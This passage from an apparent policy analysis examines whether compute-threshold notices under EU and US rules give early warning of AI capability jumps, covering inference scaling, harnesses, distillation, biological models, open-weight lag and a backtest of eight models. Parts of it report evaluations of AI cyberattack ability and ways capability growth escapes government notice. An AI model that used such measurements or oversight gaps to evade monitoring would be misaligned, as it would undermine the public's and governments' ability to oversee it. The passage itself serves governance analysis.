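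It isn't always clear which company made a modification. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may still control the weights, and the Commission would decide case by case whether the customer counts as the modifier. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that companies are still unsure when they become providers in practice.

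In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour by comparing either its capability profiles or its answers to individual questions before and after. A comparison of GPT-4o with o1 would have shown a large difference, even though the extra compute was probably small. But officials can compare behaviour only after training, so this method would help them identify new models rather than give them early warning.

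### Reasoning training in the invented notice

The October notice covers 3.0×10^26 FLOP of pre-training but doesn't specify the amount of reasoning training. The earlier forecast of a 0.50-unit gain already includes the usual progress in post-training, because it used a rate of efficiency gain chosen to match the trend in test scores. Adding the tenfold saving behind GPT-5 to that forecast would count some of this progress twice.

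To separate the two, an official can use the threefold yearly gain from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which leaves out post-training. The forecast gain is then 0.37 units before any increase in reasoning training. The table shows the forecast for different amounts of reasoning-training compute in the new model, assuming the previous model used 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 10^25 FLOP for reasoning training. The third column assumes that multiplying reasoning compute is as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by the same factor, and the last assumes that it is half as useful.

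| New reasoning compute | Total training compute | Gain if equally useful | Gain if half as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, as before | 3.1×10^26 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3×10^25 FLOP, the same share as before | 3.3×10^26 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 6×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of pre-training | 3.6×10^26 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3×10^26 FLOP, equal to pre-training | 6.0×10^26 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The trend among leading models predicts a gain of 0.55 over the year. Total compute rises by only 16% from the first row to the third, but the forecast moves from well below the trend to either just below it or clearly above it. In the last row, the more generous assumption puts the model more than eight months ahead of the trend. A developer could therefore produce a jump through reasoning training, even with a pre-training run of ordinary size. These figures exclude improvements in the reasoning methods, which could raise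 the gain further.

The available chips limit how soon this could happen. Epoch AI assumes at most 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning. At that rate, 6×10^25 FLOP would take more than six weeks on the same 78,000 chips. Pre-training ends in early March 2027, so the model could be ready in the second half of April. At 5% utilisation, the same training would last until September. Matching the pre-training compute would take at least 32 weeks on those chips, so the scenario in the last row could not happen before mid-October 2027 unless the developer used more or faster hardware.

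The European rules would not require the developer to notify the Commission again when it decided how much reasoning training to add. In March, the official would still have the October figure of 3.0×10^26 FLOP, whichever row of the table the developer had chosen.

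## Correcting for inference compute and tools

The hypothetical model's abilities can still grow after post-training ends and its parameters stop changing. Whoever runs the model can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, or put better software around it. None of this adds to the training compute the developer reported in October.

### How a finished model gains ability

At two operations per parameter for each token, a 10,000-token answer from the hypothetical model would take about 2×10^16 FLOP, or one fifteen-billionth of its pre-training compute. A user could use a thousand times as much compute on an important task, and that would still be only about one fifteen-millionth of the pre-training compute.

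*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel inference. In sequential inference, the model works through one long chain of steps and can go back to correct mistakes. In parallel inference, it makes many separate attempts, and software keeps the one that does best on some check or takes the most common answer. Earlier language models gained little from either, because their attempts were weak and they handled long texts badly. Reasoning training has since made long chains of steps more productive.

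The benefit of parallel attempts depends heavily on how the answers are checked. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts. A hundred independent attempts will include a correct program more than 99% of the time, and a good set of tests will find it. But if no software can check the answers and 20% of attempts give the same wrong answer, taking the most common answer will usually pick that one, and extra attempts make this more likely.

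A scaffold, the software around a model, adds other kinds of abilities. It can run a program the model has written and return the error message, or store notes when a task becomes too long for the model to read at once. It can also run several copies of the model as agents, with one planning the work and others carrying it out. For instance, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

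*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" and divides them by source. Inference gains come from using more compute when the model is run. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from restricted resources that the model's developer and testers never had, such as classified data or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Asset gains could be large, but secrecy makes them very hard to estimate. Systems gains spread most easily, since anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is known.

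### What extra inference is worth in training compute

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) made the first broad estimate of how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute at inference. It covered five techniques in games, vision and language, and found that the tradeoff varied by task.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
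|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many low-cost attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the result in the last row only in programming problems and formal mathematics. Where answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could substitute for only about a tenfold increase in training compute. The first row excludes tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, because a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by thinking for longer. Repeated attempts also help only when a failure doesn't prevent further tries, as it would if an intruder's first attempt set off an alarm.

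Those estimates predate reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used newer test results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The essay describes this as a 25-fold increase in inference for a tenfold reduction in training compute, although the token counts differ only 14-fold. Both ratios are within the 2023 range.

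Even 14-fold may overstate the increase in inference compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If both groups of models had followed Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data, the smaller ones would have had about a third as many parameters. Inference compute would then have increased about fivefold, or eightfold if the essay's 25-fold figure is right.

Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Extra inference can also help the larger model more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and it gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming test. But on tau2-bench, which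 simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

Some of the plateaus may be artificial. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), scores can level off because the tester limited the model's turns or time, even though it could have used more. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out repeated attempts with selection, the technique that produced the largest savings in 2023. The data do show that a small model can't catch up simply by writing longer answers, at least on the science and reasoning tests with enough public results to compare.

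### Cyberattacks and the token budget

The best measurements for a dangerous skill come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), for which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until November 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

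A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect by the time horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so tests with small budgets had understated both the models' ability and their rate of improvement.

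AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded with a cap below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Mythos on its cyber ranges with a cap of 100 million tokens, performance was still rising at the cap.

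Cybersecurity is a favourable case because an agent can test an exploit and see at once whether it worked. On HealthBench, a medical test with weaker feedback, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI also notes that results from METR, which evaluates AI agents, suggest large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

### The same model with two harnesses

A better scaffold can raise a score even while reducing compute. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from 3 September 2026 for Astra in two harnesses (the software around a model). In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's context management, which preserved the model's hidden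 reasoning between requests and summarised long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. An official who knew both the training compute and the inference compute would still have ranked the no-reasoning and maximum-effort results in the wrong order.

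OpenAI had described the cause in July, in a test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent with it.

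OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the standard harness removed something that Astra had learned to use. To that extent, the adapter revealed an ability Astra already had. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, is confusing because the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

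### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that how extra inference affects compute thresholds depends on where developers use it. If they use it at deployment, a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10^27.

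The example follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference compute therefore multiply the equivalent training compute by about 630, from 10^24 to 6×10^26 FLOP, which is close to Ord's figure.

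Ruiloba Portilla disputes the example but reports almost exactly the same exchange rate, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7. They disagree about how far the exchange continues. If gains stop after a hundredfold increase in inference compute, Ord's model reaches the equivalent of only 2.5×10^25 FLOP of training compute. Ord accepts that current techniques reach plateaus but expects companies to extend the gains, and points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

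High inference budgets also limit how widely people can use a model. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord expects this to soften the first economic effects of very capable systems. The limit offers less protection against someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as a person seeking help with a chemical weapon.

Developers can also use inference inside training, which has less clear consequences for a government. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go. The system searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose better moves than its network could find unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process. After 40 days the network played at a professional level without any search. If the same cycle worked for language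 models, a developer could turn reasoning that takes a lot of compute into ability that takes little compute to use.

Compute used this way counts towards the European total, so a notice would reflect it better than it reflects inference at deployment. But Ord reads the European rules as requiring oversight only when a model reaches the EU market, and he warns that a company could therefore improve its best model for months without anyone outside knowing. He also doubts the cycle will work as well for language models as it did for Go, and no company had shown that it does when he wrote. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence of it either, but notes that generating reasoning for training is becoming much cheaper.

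### Whether large inference budgets stay visible

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that heavy inference needs chips too. A company that ran a model with 100 times the usual inference compute for millions of customers would need very large data centres, which a government could find and measure. Ord adds that the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs, since these models also benefit from extra inference.

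The reply is right about widespread use but wrong about a single task. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. An attacker could afford hundreds of them without renting anything that a government would notice. Costs are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index falls 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another calculation that leaves out an outlier. At those rates, a result that takes 100 times the ordinary budget today would fit within today's ordinary budget in 13 to 17 months.

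A count of the chips in a data centre doesn't show whether a company is using them to answer a million simple questions or to run a thousand agents for a day. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites.

Cloud providers could look for unusual patterns, such as a customer whose use suddenly rises while it searches code for vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such a pattern would stand out, and inspecting the content of requests would raise privacy problems. No cloud provider can monitor someone who runs an openly available model on private hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the European, American and British threshold regimes attach no duty to inference. The European code of practice does ask developers to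 account for inference compute when they assess a model's risks, according to Ord, but this applies only to the developer.

Another objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that Big Sleep and similar systems relied on models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can reach dangerous abilities as ordinary models improve, even if the highest abilities remain with the largest developers. As an early warning, a notice is therefore more useful for judging what the best model might do than how many people could do something dangerous.

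### The invented model at three budgets

Assuming the usual improvement in methods, the corrected forecast put the hypothetical model 0.50 units above its predecessor. The table applies Ord's rule to budgets above a million tokens per task, the assumed limit in developers' ordinary tests in 2027. It uses the average value of k from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The last two columns are based on H100-class chips at 10% utilisation. Thirty-two such chips have about enough memory to hold a trillion parameters.

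| Inference budget per task | Equivalent pre-training | Gain over predecessor's ordinary score | Time per task on 32 chips | Tasks per day on 78,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 3×10^26 FLOP | 0.50 | 11 minutes | 330,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 1.5×10^27 FLOP | 0.77 | 1.8 hours | 33,000 |
| 100 million tokens | 7.5×10^27 FLOP | 1.04 | 18 hours | 3,300 |

Using a hundred times as much inference compute adds 0.54 units, about a year of progress at the frontier. The developer would have needed roughly 25 times as many pre-training operations to get the same gain. Yet even the highest inference setting uses less than a millionth of the model's training compute on each task, and a user could choose it at any time after release.

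The size of the gain depends on the task. With Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks, the forecast in the last row would be between 0.89 and 1.27. That forecast would stay at 0.77 if returns stopped after a tenfold increase, and every row's forecast would be 0.50 if extra thinking didn't help at all. Extra thinking may help with cyberattacks more than the table suggests. The rule implies that a twentyfold budget makes the time horizon a little under four times as long, but AISI measured a sevenfold increase. The table also assumes the same scaffold throughout, because a result like ARC Prize's has no equivalent in training compute.

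The developer's existing model can also use a larger budget. By the same rule, a hundredfold budget would raise last year's model by 0.54 units, slightly more than the new model is expected to gain at an ordinary budget. On tasks that reward long effort, someone could therefore get the forecast ability from the existing model in October 2026, before the notified run began.

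## Looking for capability jumps that trigger no notice

The developer in the invented notice at least tells the government that a large run is coming. Other developers can produce very capable models without sending a notice, because they train efficiently, learn from someone else's model, specialise in a field such as biology, work in another country or spread their training over many sites. If such a model has an ability that is new to the world, the warning system has missed a jump. If a leading developer's model already has the ability, frontier capability has not jumped, but more people can now use the ability, perhaps without the leader's safeguards.

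### Efficient training

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 is sparse, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one.

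Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* found DeepSeek's figures consistent with its hardware, though some people had suspected the company of understating its training compute. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. This matches 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 23% of their peak speed. To reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time, they would have had to run at about 70%, far above the 40% in the invented notice. The cluster had only 2,048 chips, with a combined peak of about 3×10^18 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the threshold for reporting hardware under the American proposal.

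In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

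This gain took even less compute than outsiders first thought. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1×10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pre-training, relied on a guess at how many answers the model wrote in each round. The settings DeepSeek later published imply 5.3 million answers in total, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. The training used 512 chips for about 198 hours, less than 4% of the chip time for V3's pre-training. At that ratio, the full European count for the invented run would be at most about 3.9×10^26 FLOP, compared with 4.4×10^26 under the older estimate.

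R1 was therefore below both thresholds on any estimate, and DeepSeek itself gave the first public signs of it. The V3 report, published more than three weeks before R1, mentioned that DeepSeek had used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. An official would learn more about models like this from technical reports than from notices.

R1 came close to the frontier without passing it. DeepSeek reported results for R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be the better model overall, because developers tend to publish results that favor their own models. It judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek acknowledged that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims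 that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

Later models have followed the same pattern. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and Epoch Capabilities Index scores, and it labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
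| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133.1 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, so GPT-5 makes a fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute.

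### Distillation from a stronger model

Some of this efficiency may come from other companies' models. DeepSeek says V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have taught V3 indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training. DeepSeek's total excludes the compute OpenAI used to train its models.

Deliberate distillation can save far more. DeepSeek trained several small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers from R1. One with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7% on AIME and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI finds that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 3.4×10^20 FLOP, which eight of the chips in the invented notice could complete in little more than a day. Even with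 the roughly 1.6×10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used to train the original model, the total is only a sixth of the European threshold.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost much more. It scored 83.9% on the MATH benchmark but only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. An official who saw only the MATH score would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

The teacher's developer is best placed to detect distillation, because the student's developer has to send the teacher a great many requests. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. A government would learn of this only if Anthropic told it, and no compute-notice rule requires Anthropic to do so.

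### Biological models

A specialised model can also stay below a general threshold because its subject is narrow. Biden's executive order set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The order did not explain the number, but the usual argument for a lower threshold is that models of DNA or proteins can be much smaller than general language models and still help someone design something harmful.

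Even the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would not have triggered a notice for AlphaFold 2, the most famous advance in the field. In 2020, DeepMind's model predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which at their full rated speed would have performed less than 10^22 operations in that time, under a tenth of the threshold. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

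Large biological models have since passed 10^23 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the biological threshold but less than a quarter of the European one. In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory.

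Evo 2 also shows why lowering the threshold would only partly help. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Another developer could include them and use the same amount of compute, and both notices would report the same number. To tell the two models apart, the official would need to know what data each was trained on.

No current rule in the United States or the EU replaces the order's biological threshold. The EU's notice requirement covers general-purpose models, so a developer would probably not have to give notice of a DNA model, whatever its size. An official looking for an advance like AlphaFold 2 would have to follow scientific publications and test results, which usually appear only once the model works.

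### Developers outside the government's reach

The American proposal applied to US companies and individuals. The European duty also covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but a developer that serves only Chinese customers has no reason to notify the US or the EU. Its model may become available abroad when it publishes the weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.

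Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier leaders. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

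| Tester and measure | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on a stricter comparison) |
| AISI, individual cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus on the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate would give eight months, the same as CAISI's figure.

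AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in cyber skills by six to ten months in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is an early case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. It did much worse when AISI and CAISI then tested its ability to attack computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi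 K3 in none.

Mythos was the first model to break fully into a simulated corporate network, an attack that takes 32 steps. About three months after Mythos was announced, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed model succeeds in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The lag therefore looks short if officials count first successes, but longer if they wait until a model succeeds reliably.

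Distillation may explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable. The Decoder suggests that those outputs would contain few examples of offensive hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for it. This explanation fits the scores but doesn't prove the accusation, since Moonshot could have put less effort into hacking skills. If it is right, safeguards on leading models also slow the spread of the abilities they block.

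Kimi K3's size would not show whether it crossed a threshold either. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives the model's total parameter count as 2.8 trillion. If the model used 2% of its parameters for each token, it would reach the European threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens, but if it used 5%, it would do so after about 12 trillion.

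### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also split one training run across several data centres. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that this could make the full scale of a run harder for a government to see. Developers have an innocent reason to split runs, because several sites together can supply more electricity and chips than any single site.

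Large companies already do this with their own facilities. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centres. Training over the public internet is much harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging model updates over slow connections between distant sites. An early example is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024 with contributors on three continents. It has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6×10^22 FLOP. The European threshold is about 170 times that amount, and the invented run is 5,000 times as large.

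Spreading a run over many sites mainly makes the reported figure harder to check, because no single cluster or cloud bill shows the whole run. The number of operations stays the same, and the developer must still report them. If volunteers contribute computing power, it may also be unclear who the developer is. Some developers might deliberately withhold a required notice, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls this very unlikely for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

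### Whether new abilities come from the largest runs

The main defence of thresholds against all these cases, also made in Transformer's late-2024 article, is that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. If so, efficient and foreign developers would mostly reach those abilities later, and a government that watched the largest training runs would see each new ability before it spread.

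The history of language models mostly supports this. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest computing budgets, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Developers with less compute can copy an advance, but they first have to work out how it was done and train their own model, while the leaders continue to improve. The jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 also came from leading American companies. R1-Zero was trained in a way that was new, at least publicly, but OpenAI had already shown with o1 what a reasoning model could do.

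However, the largest run of its time can fall below a fixed threshold. Transformer suggested setting one between GPT-4's compute and the amount people then expected for GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, and o1 used about 4×10^25 FLOP. Both would have been above the European threshold but below the American one, so the American rule would not have required a notice for o1, the first reasoning model. These estimates are uncertain, and GPT-5 would have reached the American threshold if its compute was only 1.5 times the estimate.

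The defence is weakest in biology, where AlphaFold 2 and the virus designs showed new abilities using models far smaller than the leading language models of their time. Kimi K3's success in front-end coding is a less convincing exception, because it ranked higher on a task that other models could already do. Epoch AI also does not rule out a developer with little compute overtaking the leaders through a major new method.

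Where the defence holds, a leader's notice also gives the government early warning of similar models from followers who won't have to send a notice. Suppose the developer in the invented notice releases its model at the end of April 2027, and open-weight models continue to trail by four to eight months. A comparable open model would then appear between the end of August and the end of December 2027. The October 2026 notice would have given the government ten to fourteen months to prepare for it, compared with six for the original model.

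## Testing the signal against past capability jumps

No government has published a dated list of the notices it has received, so nobody can count how often a real notice came before a capability jump. An analyst can still check the signal against well-known past models. Public estimates of training compute show whether the developer would have owed a notice if today's thresholds had applied everywhere at the time, and test scores show whether a jump followed.

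### The rule for counting a jump

Almost any famous model looks like a jump on some test, so the definition of a jump has to come before the choice of cases. Here, a model counts as an overall jump if it sets a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and scores more than three points above the trend line of earlier record-holders. The index suits comparisons over several years because, according to Epoch AI, it can still compare models after individual tests have become too easy for them.

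Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The rule compares models released before 2025, including o1, with an older line that rises by 6 points a year from the record of 130.0 set in June 2024, because a few months of data could not have established the faster trend. It compares later models with a newer line that rises by 14 points a year from the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the faster rate. Since September 2024, no record-holder in Epoch AI's data has been more than about two and a half points above the newer line.

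A model also counts as a jump in one domain if it is the first to complete a security test that an outside tester had already seen leading models fail. Hits, misses and false alarms are defined as before. A correct silence means there was neither a notice nor a jump.

### Eight models

The table applies the rule to eight models. The ECI scores and most of the compute estimates come from Epoch AI, which grades its confidence in each estimate. Epoch occasionally recalculates the index, so scores can differ by a few tenths of a point between editions. Its data have no compute figure for o1, so the table uses a rougher estimate that Epoch has given elsewhere.

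| Model | Compute in FLOP (quality of estimate) | What an official would have expected | What came | Notice at 10^25 | Notice at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 (likely) | A large advance | ECI 125.8, in the lead for about a year: jump | Due: hit | Not due: miss |
| o1, December 2024 | About 4×10^25 (rough) | Ordinary progress | ECI 142.7, almost 10 points above the line: jump | Due: hit | Not due: miss |
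| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.5×10^24 (confident) | Nothing | ECI 139.7, below the record: no jump | Not due: correct silence | Not due: correct silence |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 (likely) | A jump | ECI 139.1, below the record: no jump | Due: false alarm | Due: false alarm |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3.8×10^26 (likely) | A jump | ECI 137.6, below the record: no jump | Due: false alarm | Due: false alarm |
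| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | A weaker model than GPT-4.5 | ECI 150.0, less than a point above the line: no jump | Due: false alarm | Not due: correct silence |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown | Ordinary progress | First to complete a simulated network attack: jump | Almost certainly due: hit | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Ordinary progress | ECI 166, less than two points above the line: no jump | Almost certainly due: false alarm | Unknown |

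GPT-4 came out before either line begins, so its verdict is based on how long it led the index, which was more than three times as long as any later model. The hit for o1 at 10^25 assumes that OpenAI would have had to report it as a new model. If o1 counted as an update to GPT-4o, no second notice would have been due and the hit would become a miss.

A threshold of 10^25 gives three hits, four false alarms and one correct silence. It misses no jumps, mainly because nearly every leading model requires a notice. A threshold of 10^26 gives two misses, two false alarms, two correct silences and two unknowns. Mythos is the only possible hit, and the two notices that were certainly due were for models that disappointed.

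Outsiders can no longer test the signal on the models that matter most, because Epoch AI's table has no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. It does include estimates for some of that year's open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro at 9.7×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. An official who held the notices would know the missing figures.

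### The largest steps in the index

The two largest steps in the record since GPT-4, each about six points, came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. In September 2024, o1-preview raised the record from 130.0 to 135.9. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored 136.6, and in December the full version of o1 raised the record to 142.7. Between GPT-4's release and the summer of 2024, the record had risen by just over four points. The largest step since o1 was the 3.4 points that GPT-5.5 Pro added in April 2026.

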